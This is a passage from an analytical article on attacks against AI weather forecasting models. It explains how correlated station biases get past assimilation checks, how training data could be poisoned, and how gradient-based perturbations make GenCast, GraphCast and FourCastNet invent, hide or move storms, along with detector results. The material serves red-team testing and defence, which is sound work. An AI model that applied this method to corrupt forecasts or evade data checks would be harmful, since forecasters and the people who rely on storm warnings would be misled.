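A stricter limit wouldn't solve this. Even a limit of 2 would let the 0.5 °C error through, and if errors follow a bell curve, it would discard about one genuine reading in 22, compared with about one in 16,000 at a limit of 4. Many of the discarded readings would be the ones forecasters need most, because they would come from places where the background was wrong, for example where a storm was deepening faster than the earlier forecast had predicted.

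A limit of 4 also lets through larger errors. If the background had put the temperature in Paris at 16.9 °C, the false 21.9 would have scored 3.5 and passed. In this example the largest error that can pass is just under 5.7 °C, which would move the analysis by about 2.8 °C if there were no other observations nearby. An attacker could estimate the background fairly well from a recent public forecast and keep the false reading within the limit. In Paris the false reading would have conflicted with those from surrounding stations, but a lone buoy or an island station has no neighbours for comparison.

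Some errors show up only over weeks. ECMWF runs an automatic warning system that flags unusual behaviour in its incoming data. Staff then look for the cause and act if necessary, according to Dahoui, a scientist there. For example, Ingleby writes that when a balloon station's wind directions are consistently off, ECMWF temporarily rejects them and tells the station's operators.

### Errors that agree with one another

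The checks work much less well when many observations are wrong in the same way. Suppose ten stations close together measure the same temperature, each with a typical error of 1 °C, and all ten read 0.5 °C too high. If the assimilation system treats their errors as independent, it gives the average of *n* stations this weight:

weight = nσb² / (nσb² + σo²)

For ten stations that fraction is 10/11, so the analysis moves by about 0.45 °C, nearly the whole bias. The system's estimated uncertainty also shrinks, because ten independent readings that agree would normally be strong evidence.

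| Stations sharing a 0.5 °C bias | Shift in the analysis | Error the system expects in its analysis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 °C | 0.71 °C |
| 3 | 0.38 °C | 0.50 °C |
| 10 | 0.45 °C | 0.30 °C |
| 100 | 0.50 °C | 0.10 °C |

With one station, the false shift is well within the error the system allows for. With ten stations it is 1.5 times that error, and with a hundred it is five times. An ensemble that takes its starting spread from these error estimates would be too narrow as well as off-centre.

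Checking stations against their neighbours doesn't catch a small error that they all share, and can even make the false readings look better. If one station reads 5.6 °C too high and its nine neighbours are accurate, the neighbours and the background together give an estimate with an expected error of only 0.32 °C. The bad station scores 5.3 against that estimate, and the software rejects it. But if all ten stations read 0.5 °C too high, the other nine raise the estimate by 0.45 °C. The tenth then differs from it by only 0.05 °C, and the check lowers its score from 0.35 to 0.05.

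Much depends on the assumption that errors are independent. Ingleby writes that weather services generally assume this for errors at different heights within one balloon ascent, and that the assumption "has received very little study". Ingleby found it roughly right for the common Vaisala radiosondes. The clearest exception was humidity high in the troposphere, where the correlation between errors at neighbouring levels reached about 0.4, probably because sunlight affects the sensor at all those heights. The study concerns single ascents, but stations that use the same instrument could share an error for similar reasons.

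A weather service could protect itself by assuming that neighbouring stations share their errors. It would then give the ten stations no more weight than one, and the false bias would move the analysis by only 0.25 °C. But on ordinary days, when the stations are independent, it would lose good information, and the typical error of the analysis would rise from 0.30 to 0.52 °C. The correction is worthwhile where shared errors are common and measurable. ECMWF already allows for correlated errors between the channels of some satellite instruments, and Ingleby reports that this improved performance. But correlations estimated from past data won't include one that an attacker creates later.

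Visiting ten stations with a heat source would be laborious, but someone who broke into the network that collects their reports could change all ten at once. A faulty software update from the instruments' manufacturer could do the same without an attacker. States may have a wider interest in this kind of manipulation. Probasco (2026) argues in *The Data Is the Target* that the spread of AI analysis creates an opportunity to corrupt data as a military strategy, which could also have serious consequences for civilian users.

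A bias is easier to detect the longer it lasts. In the example, the average departure of ten untampered stations varies by about 1.05 °C from one analysis to the next, mostly because the background's error varies. A shift of 0.5 °C on a single day can't be distinguished from that variation. Over a month of twice-daily comparisons, the average would settle to within about 0.14 °C if the background's errors were independent from one comparison to the next, and the bias would stand out. Long-term monitoring can therefore catch a slow instrument drift but not a bias introduced for six hours before a storm.

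Testers should concentrate on small errors that many observations share, since the existing checks already deal with most large isolated ones. They could take a past period, add the same small bias to 10, 30 or 100 stations for a few hours or a few weeks, and rerun both the assimilation and the AI model. They could then use the difference between the new and original forecasts in the cost calculation for a user such as the builder. Adding the error directly to the analysis takes less computing, but it skips the checks and so can't show whether they work. Isolated stations need a separate test with larger errors, just below the rejection limit.

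A shift of half a degree over one district may well make no difference, because many small errors fade. The errors that matter are the ones the atmosphere or the model amplifies. An attacker who used the model's gradients to choose the pattern of errors could probably do more damage than a uniform bias of the same size.

### Poisoned training data

A false live observation affects only the forecasts that start from analyses it has influenced. Newer observations gradually correct the analysis, so the damage usually ends within days. Training-data poisoning corrupts the data a model learns from, so it could affect every forecast from the next model until somebody finds the fault and retrains it. One false reading can do both kinds of harm, because it enters the current analysis and then, unless someone flags it, the archive used for training.

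There are good reasons to share Mahendran and colleagues' view that ERA5 is hard to poison. Research groups all over the world hold copies of it, so a simple file comparison would reveal any change to the central archive. An attacker who altered the raw observations before ECMWF produced the reanalysis would have had to get past the assimilation checks year after year. At one state every six hours, the record from 1979 to 2022 contains about 64,000 states, so a few false ones would have little influence on what a model learns about ordinary weather. Developers also compare a new model with its predecessor and with physics-based models before putting it into use, which gives them another chance to notice general damage.

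A large training set gives less protection against an attack meant to make a model fail only in one rare situation, such as a certain kind of storm in one region. ERA5 may contain only a few dozen such storms, and average scores would hardly change if the model forecast them badly. The later stages of training are also more exposed than the main one. The fine-tuning data for AIFS v2 contain only about 10,000 states at six-hour intervals, some of them from a prototype system. Fewer people are likely to hold copies of prototype data, and changing one state has more effect in a smaller set.

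Copies are useful only if someone makes them before the tampering, keeps them out of reach of whoever controls the original, and compares the two. *Why Germany is building an ark for US climate data* (Schwägerl, 2026) describes how scientists in Germany are preparing to move large amounts of US climate data to repositories in Hamburg because they fear that the Trump administration might meddle with it. The government wouldn't need to break in, because it already controls the data. Later users could check the American archives against the copies.

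The argument from ERA5 mostly fails for a model that retrains continuously on new data. Last week's observations have no long-standing copies, and nobody has had years to examine them. Retraining can also hide a bias that would otherwise become visible. If a group of stations starts to read 0.5 °C too high, the equations in a physics-based model don't change, so the departures still show the bias, although they shrink somewhat as it shifts the analysis. A model that keeps learning from those stations learns to predict the biased values. If its forecasts also serve as the background, the departures can shrink towards zero, so that monitoring them no longer reveals the bias.

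Models that learn directly from raw observations, such as ECMWF's experimental AI-DOP, have no check against a background unless their developers add one. ECMWF describes AI-DOP's forecasts as skilful, and such a model might still cope well with bad data. Real archives contain many faulty readings, so a model could learn in training that one type of instrument is unreliable, or that a report which disagrees with its neighbours should get little weight. It would have less opportunity to learn about coordinated errors, which are rarer and may not have been labelled as errors. With conventional assimilation, a tester can estimate from σo and σb how far ten biased stations will move the analysis. A model like AI-DOP has no published equivalent of these values, so the tester has to feed it the biased readings and measure how far the forecast moves.

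## Small computed changes to the input that produce false forecasts

A bias of half a degree at ten stations is a blunt way to change a forecast, because it pushes every reading in the same direction whether or not the forecast depends on it. Someone with a copy of the model can calculate which values matter for a particular forecast and which way to push each one. Researchers state the problem like this, with x for the analysis, f for the model and δ for the change:

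choose δ so that f(x + δ) comes as close as possible to the target, while the size of δ stays below ε

The target is the false forecast the attacker wants, such as a hurricane at Tampa, or calm weather where a hurricane is coming. The limit ε, often called the budget, is meant to keep the change small enough to escape notice. A δ that comes close to solving the problem is called an adversarial perturbation. Studies measure its size in different units, and a limit that is strict in one unit can be very loose in another.

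### Why the search is cheap

AI weather models are differentiable, so software can work backwards through a model's calculations to find how much the forecast would change for a small change in each input value. These numbers form the gradient. One backward pass covers every input value and takes about as much computation as a few forecasts. Without it, an attacker would have to change the values slightly, one at a time, and rerun the forecast after each change, and the version of GenCast that Imgrund and colleagues attacked has more than five million values in each state.

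Having so many values also explains how tiny changes can have large effects. In a linear model, where the effects of separate changes simply add up, a change that follows the gradient moves the forecast much further than a typical random change of the same overall size. With *n* input values, the ratio is

effect of computed change ÷ effect of random change = √n

For five million values that is about 2,200. The random changes mostly cancel, while the computed ones all work in the same direction. Weather models aren't linear, so the figure is only a guide, but *FABLE* reports a measured comparison for global temperature forecasts. The best of a batch of random changes missed the target by about sixty times as much as a standard gradient method did, even though the random changes were eight times larger.

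The gradient method requires the model's weights, which are easy to get. *FABLE* lists GraphCast and GenCast from Google DeepMind, FourCastNet from Nvidia, Aurora from Microsoft and Prithvi-WxC from IBM and NASA as openly released. The method also takes little computing time. In *Adversarial Attacks on Downstream Weather Forecasting Models* (Deng, Santos and colleagues, 2025), each false hurricane track took about nine minutes to compute on one data-centre processor.

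### Invented and hidden events in GenCast

GenCast is harder to attack than most models. It starts each twelve-hour step with random noise and refines it over 40 rounds into a weather map that fits the two previous states. A two-day forecast takes 160 rounds, too many to work backwards through, and a change that succeeds with one draw of noise may fail with another. Imgrund and colleagues searched for changes using a shortened version with two rounds per step, then measured their effect on the median of five GenCast forecasts.

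For invented events, the researchers picked 100 places at random from the world's 1,000 most populous urban centres and gave each a random date in 2022. The input came from ERA5 on a grid with one-degree spacing, or about 110 kilometres at the equator. They altered the input for two days before each date, aiming in turn for forecasts of strong wind, high temperature and heavy rain. They give the size of the allowed changes as a percentage "increase in noise", with a maximum of 0.25 per cent.

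| Target | Average change in the forecast at the largest budget | Average budget needed for an extreme forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 30.7 m/s | about 0.08% |
| Temperature | 24.6 °C | about 0.08% |
| Rain over 12 hours | 221 mm | below 0.05% |

The study's procedure sets the threshold for an extreme forecast at a departure from the seasonal norm that a typical place sees about once a century. This threshold is a world average, so places with very different climates share it.

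A change that just reaches the threshold is more worrying than the largest changes in the table, because people might believe the resulting forecast. It also takes only about a third of the budget. Adding 24.6 °C to an ordinary July afternoon in Leipzig gives roughly 50 °C, which a forecaster would reject at once.

A failed attack is weak evidence that a model is robust. Two older attack methods, one designed for image generators and one for robot controllers, did much worse than the researchers' own, and neither made GenCast forecast extreme wind or rain within the budget. A red team that had tried only these two might have concluded that no attack could make GenCast forecast a false storm. Even the researchers' method lost two-thirds of its effect on rain when they replaced its two-round search with a simpler one.

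Imgrund and colleagues also tried to hide three real events, using the full budget two and a half days before each event's peak:

- **Cyclone Amphan** brought heavy rain and flooding to South Asia in May 2020, and GenCast predicted the rain correctly from the unaltered input. With the altered input, the rain disappeared from the target region. The forecast showed the storm releasing its rain over the ocean and weakening before it reached land, which is a believable course of events.
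- **The European heat wave of 2006** vanished from the forecast even in areas outside the target region. But the attack overshot, and the forecast showed 5 to 10 °C around the North Sea at the height of the heat wave. An attacker could avoid this by aiming for a particular temperature instead of the lowest possible one.
- **Hurricane Katrina** (2005) no longer came ashore near New Orleans. The researchers lowered the forecast wind there and raised it at another site, and the predicted track moved to that site. The centre of low pressure moved with it, although the search had targeted only the wind.

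The researchers chose these cases themselves and give no success rate for hiding events. Still, GenCast lost all three.

### What the 0.25 per cent measures

The attack by Imgrund and colleagues alters each variable across the whole grid. They write in their abstract, as they did in their preprint of April 2025, that it changes "less than 0.1 % of the measurements". That percentage is a noise level, though most readers would take it to be the share of measurements changed.

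The description of that noise level allows two readings. The researchers limit the increase in noise to 0.25 per cent of the standard deviation of the background error. Perhaps the change itself has that size. If the background temperature is typically wrong by 1 °C, the attack would then shift temperatures by a typical 0.0025 °C. Alternatively, 0.25 per cent could be the rise in total noise after the attacker has added the change. Independent errors combine through their squares, so a change of size *s*, measured as a fraction of the background error, raises the total noise from 1 to √(1 + s²). For a rise of 0.25 per cent:

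s = √(1.0025² − 1) ≈ 0.07

The change would then be about 7 per cent of the background error, or 0.07 °C in the example, which is 28 times as large as under the other interpretation. The 0.08 per cent that was enough for extreme wind or temperature would correspond to 4 per cent.

The study's detection test supports the larger figure. The test assumes that natural errors in the analysis have a constant and exactly known variance, and it flags an analysis whose variance is too high. For each attack, the researchers took the smallest change that would produce an extreme forecast and calculated the chance of detection. The chance was 3.07 per cent for wind, 2.96 per cent for temperature and 0.20 per cent for rain. The robot-controller method had a 45.85 per cent chance of detection for temperature, although on average it reached the temperature threshold within the 0.25 per cent budget.

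On the smaller reading, a change at the full budget would raise the variance by 0.0025², or about 0.0006 per cent. Chance makes the variance of five million values fluctuate by about 0.06 per cent, a hundred times as much, so the test could hardly have caught nearly half the cases. On the larger reading, the variance rises by 0.5 per cent, which a test on that many values can detect.

A typical change of 0.07 °C is still far too small for a check on individual readings to reject. The detection rates are less conclusive than they look. The test assumes that the defender knows the noise perfectly, which no weather service does, but it examines only the total variance and ignores the pattern of the changes. Imgrund and colleagues accept that a test for physical inconsistencies might do better.

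### Whether one satellite would be enough

Imgrund and colleagues base their claim about a single satellite on an average. About 100 satellites contribute to ECMWF's analyses, so each accounts on average for about 1 per cent of the total observation error. They set their maximum at 0.25 per cent to stay well below that. This maximum limits how much error the satellite adds, but the damage comes from the pattern of the error, and it's not clear that one satellite could produce the pattern needed.

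In the experiments, the researchers edited the analysis directly. An attacker with one satellite controls only that satellite's readings, and would have to find false readings that the assimilation system turns into the chosen winds, temperatures and humidities at each level of the atmosphere across the globe. Such readings may not exist for many patterns.

The researchers acknowledge this gap. They reply that polar-orbiting satellites pass over every grid point about twice a day, so an attacker could make changes worldwide, and that their limits on the change are conservative. They also expect future models to take in observations directly, which would let an attacker compute gradients for the readings themselves. This last point seems the strongest, since ECMWF's experimental AI-DOP already works from raw observations. No one has yet tested whether false readings would produce a false analysis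 in the systems now in operation. The teams that attacked FourCastNet and GraphCast didn't run their changes through an assimilation system either.

The attacker also has to alter the readings before the analysis exists, so they can't know exactly what they are changing. Imgrund and colleagues suggest working from a forecast of the analysis. That forecast would typically be off by about the size of the background error, which is 14 times the largest change they allow. A change computed this way may well still work, but the search they describe starts from the real states.

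Weather services also start a new forecast from a fresh analysis every few hours. An invented hurricane that appeared in one forecast and vanished from the next would make forecasters suspicious, so the attacker would have to keep up the manipulation until people had acted on the false forecast. The researchers agree that this makes the attack more complex. They add that it could also help the attacker, because each analysis carries forward information from earlier ones and many smaller changes might be harder to detect than one larger change, but they tested neither possibility.

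Imgrund and colleagues note that an attacker without the model's weights could try to train a copy from the service's published forecasts, but this would be slow because the attacker can't choose the inputs. A change computed on one model might also work on another. *FABLE* leaves that question to future work, although it matters for any service that runs a private version of a public model.

Known intrusions have been much cruder. Arif and colleagues cite a September 2014 attack on NOAA that compromised four websites and temporarily disrupted satellite image feeds. Interrupting a feed is far easier than making millions of coordinated changes to its data, and everyone can see the interruption.

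There is good evidence that GenCast reacts strongly to small, well-chosen changes in its input, but much less reason to believe that someone could exploit this through one satellite today. Testers can study the weakness without settling that question, because they can edit the analysis themselves. Imgrund and colleagues reported the weakness to GenCast's developers and recommend testing future models against attacks like theirs.

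### Limits on where the change can go

An attacker may control only one region's data, or only one kind of measurement. Arif and colleagues tested attacks with such restrictions on FourCastNet, which produces a single forecast without random noise. They used a version with 20 variables on a quarter-degree grid, and tried to make its 24-hour forecast resemble the weather 120 hours ahead. With no restrictions they largely succeeded. The altered forecast's temperature map was closer to the 120-hour target than to the real weather at 24 hours.

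They then allowed changes only to surface temperature, added penalties for rough patterns and extreme values, and got similar results. When they also confined the change to a patch over South America, the forecast there changed but did not match the target. They suspect that the model mixes in influences from surrounding areas, which dilutes a local change. Someone who controls the data from one region may therefore be able to change a forecast without being able to choose what it shows. The study presents its results as maps and gives no success rate over many dates.

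Arif and colleagues describe their changes as smaller than random noise that has little effect on FourCastNet's average forecast. By their measure of overall size, the temperature-only change was 57 per cent as large as the noise, and the South American patch 11 per cent. But the noise alters all 20 variables everywhere, by a typical 0.3 standard deviations, while the patch alters one variable on about 6 per cent of the grid. Counting only the values that it alters, the patch has a typical size of

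0.105 × 0.3 × √(20 ÷ 0.058) ≈ 0.6 standard deviations

The same calculation gives almost 0.8 for the temperature-only change. If these figures are in the model's usual standardised units, as the study's formula implies, 0.6 corresponds to more than 12 °C, because surface temperature across the globe and the seasons has a standard deviation of about 21 °C in the ERA5 data that *FABLE* uses. A weather service would notice an error that large in its map of South America.

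*FABLE* tests attacks on the forecast for a single location. Its global experiments use a rebuilt FourCastNet that predicts one variable at a time on a very coarse grid, with points about 600 kilometres apart at the equator, and the attacker tries to raise or lower the temperature forecast by 9 to 10 °C. The method splits the input into smooth, large-scale patterns and fine detail, and puts most of the change into the detail. This better preserves the resemblance between neighbouring places and successive times, which a detector might check.

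*FABLE* allows no value to change by more than 2.5 standard deviations. For global temperature, this permits a change of more than 50 °C at a single point, though the average change over all points was about 0.2 °C. The changes were less than half as large as those of a standard gradient method, but the resulting forecasts missed the temperature target by nearly five times as much. In a separate test on rain in North America, using a regional model, *FABLE*'s method missed its targets by about as much as random changes did. It was still stealthier than random changes because it did far less damage to the forecast elsewhere.

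Three off-the-shelf anomaly detectors caught 7, 53 and 95 per cent of *FABLE*'s altered temperature inputs. The one that caught 95 per cent also raised about one false alarm for every two correct ones, even though the test contained many altered inputs. At a weather service, where attacks are rare or absent, nearly all its alarms would be false.

### Moving a hurricane's track

People preparing for a hurricane want to know its track, which weather services extract from the forecast with separate software. Deng and colleagues attacked the combination of GraphCast, an older Google DeepMind model that produces one forecast at a time, and TempestExtremes, a tracking program. TempestExtremes looks for low pressure with a warm core and links the locations into a track. It follows fixed rules and has no gradient, so the researchers trained a neural network to imitate it and used that network's gradient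 to search for changes to the input.

One version of the attack edited GraphCast's finished forecast before TempestExtremes processed it. This produced 75 per cent of the target tracks for ten major storms. But an attacker who can rewrite a weather service's forecasts has already broken into the service and has little need for a subtle method.

The version relevant to tampered inputs changes only the two states from which GraphCast starts. This version produced 65 per cent of the target tracks, compared with 4 per cent for an older gradient method, and 24 per cent of the predicted tracks matched no target. A target counted as produced if at least half of its points lay within 2 degrees, or about 220 kilometres, of the predicted track at the same time. This definition is generous, and when the researchers compared individual grid points instead, the attack hit only 38 per cent of the target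 locations. The forecasts ran for nine and a half days, and two starting states give an attacker limited control over a period that long.

How far the attacker wants to move the storm makes a big difference. For Hurricane Zeta (2020), the researchers tried four false tracks at different average distances from the original:

| Distance from the original track | Result |
|---|---|
| 755 km | Original track gone, but no storm on the false track |
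| 480 km | Storm followed the start of the false track, then left it |
| 240 km | False track produced |
| 180 km | False track produced |

They also succeeded in removing Zeta from the forecast altogether. Hiding this storm was easier than making the forecast place it far away. If the same holds for other storms, that is bad for users like the builder, because a concealed storm costs them much more than an invented one.

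The limit on the change was again loose, at three standard deviations for each value. Deng and colleagues report that the altered winds and surface pressures stayed within the range found in 285 other cyclone cases, and that some upper-air values "slightly exceed" it. The excess is large in physical units. Meteorologists track the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hPa, usually between 5 and 6 kilometres. The highest altered value works out at about 6,460 metres, about 430 metres above the highest in the comparison cases. The simplest check for impossible values should catch that. The researchers expect a tighter limit to solve the problem, but it would presumably also weaken the attack.

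Their detector, which looked for unusual patterns in the input, flagged three of the ten altered inputs at its most sensitive setting. After they adjusted it using examples of the attack, it flagged eight, with no false alarms among the ten unaltered inputs. At the strictest setting it flagged none of the altered inputs, with or without the adjustment. Ten storms are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate for a service that runs several forecasts a day.

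### The same search in meteorology

Meteorologists also look for the most damaging small change, for reasons unrelated to attackers. *Error Growth Dynamic and Predictability of Tropical Cyclone* (2026) applies a technique called conditional nonlinear optimal perturbation to five-day tropical cyclone forecasts from FuXi, a Chinese AI weather model, with Typhoon Chanthu as the main example. The technique finds the change to the starting state, within a size limit, that most affects the forecast. Interactions between weather systems were crucial to the rapid growth of these changes. The next step is to use the results to decide where extra observations would most improve cyclone forecasts.

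*Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions* (2026) looks for input changes that alter a rain forecast and could also occur in the real atmosphere. It contrasts these with adversarial perturbations, which exploit quirks of the model. The two are hard to tell apart by the size of their effect. If a small change to the analysis removes a hurricane from the forecast, the model may have a fault, or the real hurricane may have depended on equally small differences in the atmosphere.

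## Telling a model's fault from the real sensitivity of the atmosphere

In a chaotic atmosphere, a tiny change today can change next week's weather, so a model whose forecasts ignored small changes would be a bad one. If a small edit to the analysis removes a hurricane from GenCast's forecast, the size of the effect alone doesn't show that GenCast is wrong. Errors are easier to identify in image classifiers. A photograph of a cat still shows a cat after someone changes every pixel by an invisible amount, so a classifier that then labels it a truck is wrong. Chatbot testers have much the same advantage, since an answer that breaks the policy breaks it however the user worded the request.

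A model has a fault if its response differs from that of the real atmosphere. With x for the analysis, δ for the change, f for the model and A for the real atmosphere:

fault = [f(x + δ) − f(x)] − [A(x + δ) − A(x)]

Suppose an edit lowers the forecast wind at Tampa by 30 metres per second. If the same change to the real air would have lowered the wind by 28, the fault is only 2 metres per second, even if a hurricane disappears from the forecast. If the real wind would have dropped by 1, the fault is 29. A model can also react too little. If the forecast wind drops by 1 when the real wind would have dropped by 30, the fault is again 29, in the other direction.

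Nobody can observe A(x + δ), because the atmosphere runs only once. Testers have to use a physics-based model instead, and that model has its own faults. For example, its grid is usually too coarse for individual clouds, so it estimates their effects with simplified formulas. In *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026) warn that disagreement with such a model doesn't by itself make an AI model wrong. Testers can allow for this by running several physics-based models, or one at several resolutions, and counting the AI model's response as a fault only if it falls well outside the range of those results.

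During an attack the real air is in state x and only the analysis contains δ, so the forecast is wrong whether or not the model has a fault, but the remedy depends on whether it does. If a physics-based model reacts to δ as strongly as the AI model does, the problem is in the observations. Retraining the AI model to react less would make it less faithful to the atmosphere, and a physics-based forecast from the same analysis would be just as wrong. If the physics-based model hardly reacts, the AI model has a weakness that its developers could repair and that a physics-based forecast would expose. No published attack on GenCast, GraphCast or FourCastNet seems to have included running a physics-based model from the altered analysis.

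### Attacked forecasts that look unlike real weather

In *Guided Diffusion Sampling for Precipitation Forecast Interventions*, Ueyama, Kawamoto and Kera want to know whether people could one day weaken dangerous rain by slightly altering the atmosphere. They need changes that would affect the real atmosphere and not just the model, so they looked for indirect evidence of a real effect.

They collected all 219 events worldwide in 2022 in which twelve-hour rain exceeded the seasonal norm by about 67 millimetres. For each event they altered the later of GenCast's two input states, trying to reduce its rain forecast for the next twelve hours within 2 degrees of the spot. They changed only temperature and wind. They left out humidity, the obvious choice, because they imagine such interventions taking place over the open ocean, where the sea replaces lost moisture too quickly.

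The researchers made one set of changes with Imgrund and colleagues' attack, which searches directly for the most effective edit. They took the attack's size limit, which they give as 0.07 in normalised units, from the original code. This fits the larger of the two possible readings of the "0.25 per cent" in Imgrund and colleagues' study. The researchers made the other set with their own method, which works inside GenCast. GenCast refines random noise into a weather map in rounds. The method nudges the map towards less rain at nearly every round, and the remaining rounds pull it back towards ordinary weather.

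| Method | Average cut in target rain | Extreme grid points brought below the threshold | Disturbance elsewhere (attack = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial attack | 95% | 100% | 100 |
| Guided, weakest setting | 31% | 78% | 6 |
| Guided, middle setting | 72% | 99.7% | 16 |
| Guided, strongest setting | 85% | 100% | 22 |

The attack removed more rain than the guided method, but its changes made less physical sense. In forecasts for India and Mozambique, the rain disappeared from the target area and the surroundings hardly changed. The guided method moved some of the rain into neighbouring areas.

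The researchers then made three checks. They first looked at the height of the changes, because heavy rain forms mostly in the lower and middle troposphere. The guided changes were concentrated there, while the adversarial ones were largest at upper levels, for both temperature and wind. This is suggestive but not proof, because upper-level temperature does affect how easily air rises, as the researchers acknowledge, and the check covers only the changes themselves, not how the real atmosphere would respond to them.

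Next they compared GenCast's internal state (the numbers inside the network as it refines a map) in the attacked and guided runs with its internal state when it works from real reanalysis. During an attack, the two states at first grew more alike, then moved sharply apart about two-thirds of the way through. In a case from Brazil, the attacked run ended in a different cluster of internal states from the real weather. The guided runs stayed closer to the real weather, but they had a built-in advantage because the guided method makes its changes through GenCast's own refining process, and this check also relies on GenCast. If GenCast is wrong about what weather is plausible, the check will be wrong in the same way.

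Finally, the researchers gave the same altered states to GraphCast, which has a different design. The adversarial changes reduced the rain in India and Brazil but not enough in Japan, where a typhoon caused the rain. The guided changes worked in India and Brazil and partly in Japan. The researchers treat failure to transfer as a sign that a change exploits a quirk of one model. That seems right, but success is harder to interpret because GraphCast and GenCast come from the same company and were trained on the same reanalysis. A change could work on both because the atmosphere is sensitive to it or because the models have the same fault, and three sets of maps aren't enough to tell which.

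The study did not run a physics-based model. It describes this as a more rigorous test but leaves it to future work, because such models need a balanced starting state, in which wind and pressure fit together, and an unbalanced change may quickly die away. If a change removed the rain in GenCast but died away in a physics-based model, that would be good evidence of a fault in GenCast. The red team would first have to rule out that the change died away only because of how they had inserted it. They could do this by passing the change through data assimilation, for example.

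Froelich and Engelke (2026), in *Exploring Adversarial Attacks in AI Weather Models*, report a more visible flaw. They attacked a quarter-degree version of GraphCast and could steer the tracks of tropical cyclones, but temperature, wind and the heights of pressure surfaces changed too gently from place to place for a real storm. GraphCast already tends to blur strong storms, and the attacks made this worse, even in a version that other researchers had retrained to keep fine detail. Forecasters could look for extra blur around a suspicious storm, but they would have no storm to inspect if an attack had hidden it. The conference abstract also gives no figures for how strong the extra blur is.

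### How fast small errors grow

Selz and Craig, in *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026), compared AI and physics-based models directly, using small, unoptimised changes. They took ECMWF's estimates of the error in its analysis, shrank them to a thousandth of their size, and added them to a single analysis from 26 June 2021. They made five forecasts with each of six AI models, then did the same with ICON, a German physics-based model, at four resolutions.

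In ICON's finest version, the variance of the wind across the five forecasts grew about 100,000-fold in twelve hours, so typical wind differences grew about 300-fold. The growth began in areas of rain and spread to larger scales. Coarser versions of ICON behaved similarly. Two of the AI models, Huawei's Pangu-Weather and Microsoft's Aurora, showed no such rapid growth. GraphCast's differences grew at the rate closest to ICON's, but they were spread evenly over the map and were only weakly related to rain. Selz and Craig traced them to numerical noise. In FourCastNet and NeuralGCM, the rapid growth disappeared when the models ran on ordinary processors instead of graphics processors.

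A tester who makes a tiny change to the input could mistake rounding errors for sensitivity. Running the unaltered forecast twice on the same hardware reveals random variation between runs. It won't reveal every rounding effect, so the tester should also repeat the experiment on another processor or at higher numerical precision.

After two days the differences grew at about the same rate in every model, doubling roughly once a day. That is reassuring for everyday forecasting, where errors in the analysis are a thousand times larger than those in this experiment. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in four AI ensemble models. Across distances of 4,000 kilometres and more, the spread of 50 forecasts grew much as it does in ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. At around 400 kilometres, the ensemble version of NeuralGCM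 started with less than a tenth of the physics-based spread and stayed below it throughout. Both studies used the same starting date, which Selz and Craig chose for its strong thunderstorms over North America, so the results could differ in a calmer week or another season.

Attacks fall between these two sizes of error. In ICON, differences grew faster if they started out smaller than about 10 per cent of today's analysis error. The largest changes in the attack on GenCast were probably about 7 per cent of the background error. At that size, a physics-based model may behave differently from an AI model, so agreement on ordinary errors doesn't show that the models would agree about an attack.

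The same kind of model reacts too weakly to tiny random differences and very strongly to computed ones, because random differences mostly cancel while a computed change follows the model's gradient. Physics-based models also have directions in which errors grow unusually fast. Meteorologists find them with an adjoint, a program that works backwards through the physics-based model much as an attacker works backwards through a network. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) describes a comparison of an AI model's gradients with those of a physics-based model for wind energy over the Bay of Biscay. The two matched closely, though the AI model's gradients were smoother, so some of the sensitivity that attackers exploit is probably a real property of the atmosphere.

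Researchers disagree about why AI models miss the early burst of error growth, and about whether it matters. Selz and Craig blame errors in the analyses used as training data. A model can't learn the effect of a difference of 0.1 per cent of the analysis error when every training example contains the full error. Even a perfectly trained single-forecast model should then give nearly the same forecast for slightly different starting states. Hassanzadeh and colleagues found that AI models also miss the burst when trained on simulated data with no assimilation errors. They blame coarse training data, which leave out the small, fast motions where the growth begins.

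Hassanzadeh and colleagues separately tested the four versions of Pangu-Weather that Huawei published, which step forward by 24, 6, 3 or 1 hours. The 24-hour version showed no burst of error growth and gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. The 1-hour version came close to ICON's rapid error growth but was useful for only 2.0 days. If this trade-off is general, making a model's sensitivity more realistic could make its forecasts worse. Selz and Craig see no sign so far that the missing burst harms routine forecasts, but suspect it could matter in rare situations, such as when a tropical cyclone moves into the middle latitudes and changes the weather downstream.

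### Disturbances with known effects

Some faults can be detected without a physics-based run because theory gives the answer. A disturbance over Japan can't affect the weather in Brazil within an hour, since no signal in the air travels that fast. Most physics-based models pass information only between nearby points at each step, so this limit is built in. *Recommendations for Comprehensive and Independent Evaluation of Machine Learning-Based Earth System Models* (2024) points out that AI models need separate tests for it.

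Hakim and Masanam (2023), in *Dynamical Tests of a Deep-Learning Weather Prediction Model*, expected Pangu-Weather to fail such a test. They started from the average winter or summer atmosphere and subtracted, at every step, the drift that the model would produce from that average state alone:

next state = f(current state) − [f(average state) − average state]

Nothing changes until the researchers add a disturbance, so whatever develops afterwards should come from it. In one test they lowered the 500 hPa pressure surface by 100 metres over part of the North Pacific and left the air at rest. After an hour, air was flowing towards the low at about 5 metres per second. After three hours the wind had reached 10 metres per second and was turning to the right, and after six it blew almost along the height contours, as expected on a rotating Earth. In another test, weak low-pressure areas in the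 tropical Atlantic grew into hurricanes only if they began more than about 5 hPa deep. A disturbance that had grown rapidly with moisture in the air died when the researchers removed all of it.

In Hakim and Masanam's tests, no disturbance had an immediate worldwide effect. This is fairly strong evidence that the model has learned how weather develops, since its training data contained no such artificial states. But they judged the results by eye against earlier research and ran no physics-based model for comparison, so a model could pass all their tests and still exaggerate the effect of a particular pattern of small changes by a factor of five.

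The tests are also hard to transfer between models. Limon (2025), in *The Intersection of AI and Climate Modeling*, applied two of them to two versions of GraphCast. By the fourth day of the cyclone test, the version with 13 vertical levels showed disturbances over Japan and the United States that were unrelated to the one Limon had added. The version with 37 levels produced a more realistic cyclone but also had stray signals. Limon suspects that the drift correction caused them, because it left larger errors in GraphCast than in the other models. The correction is harder to apply to GraphCast because the model takes two earlier states as input. Even Pangu-Weather produced a much weaker cyclone than in the original study when Limon ran it in fixed six-hour steps. A red team that finds a stray signal therefore has to repeat the run without the added disturbance before calling the signal a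 model fault.

### Defences against false inputs

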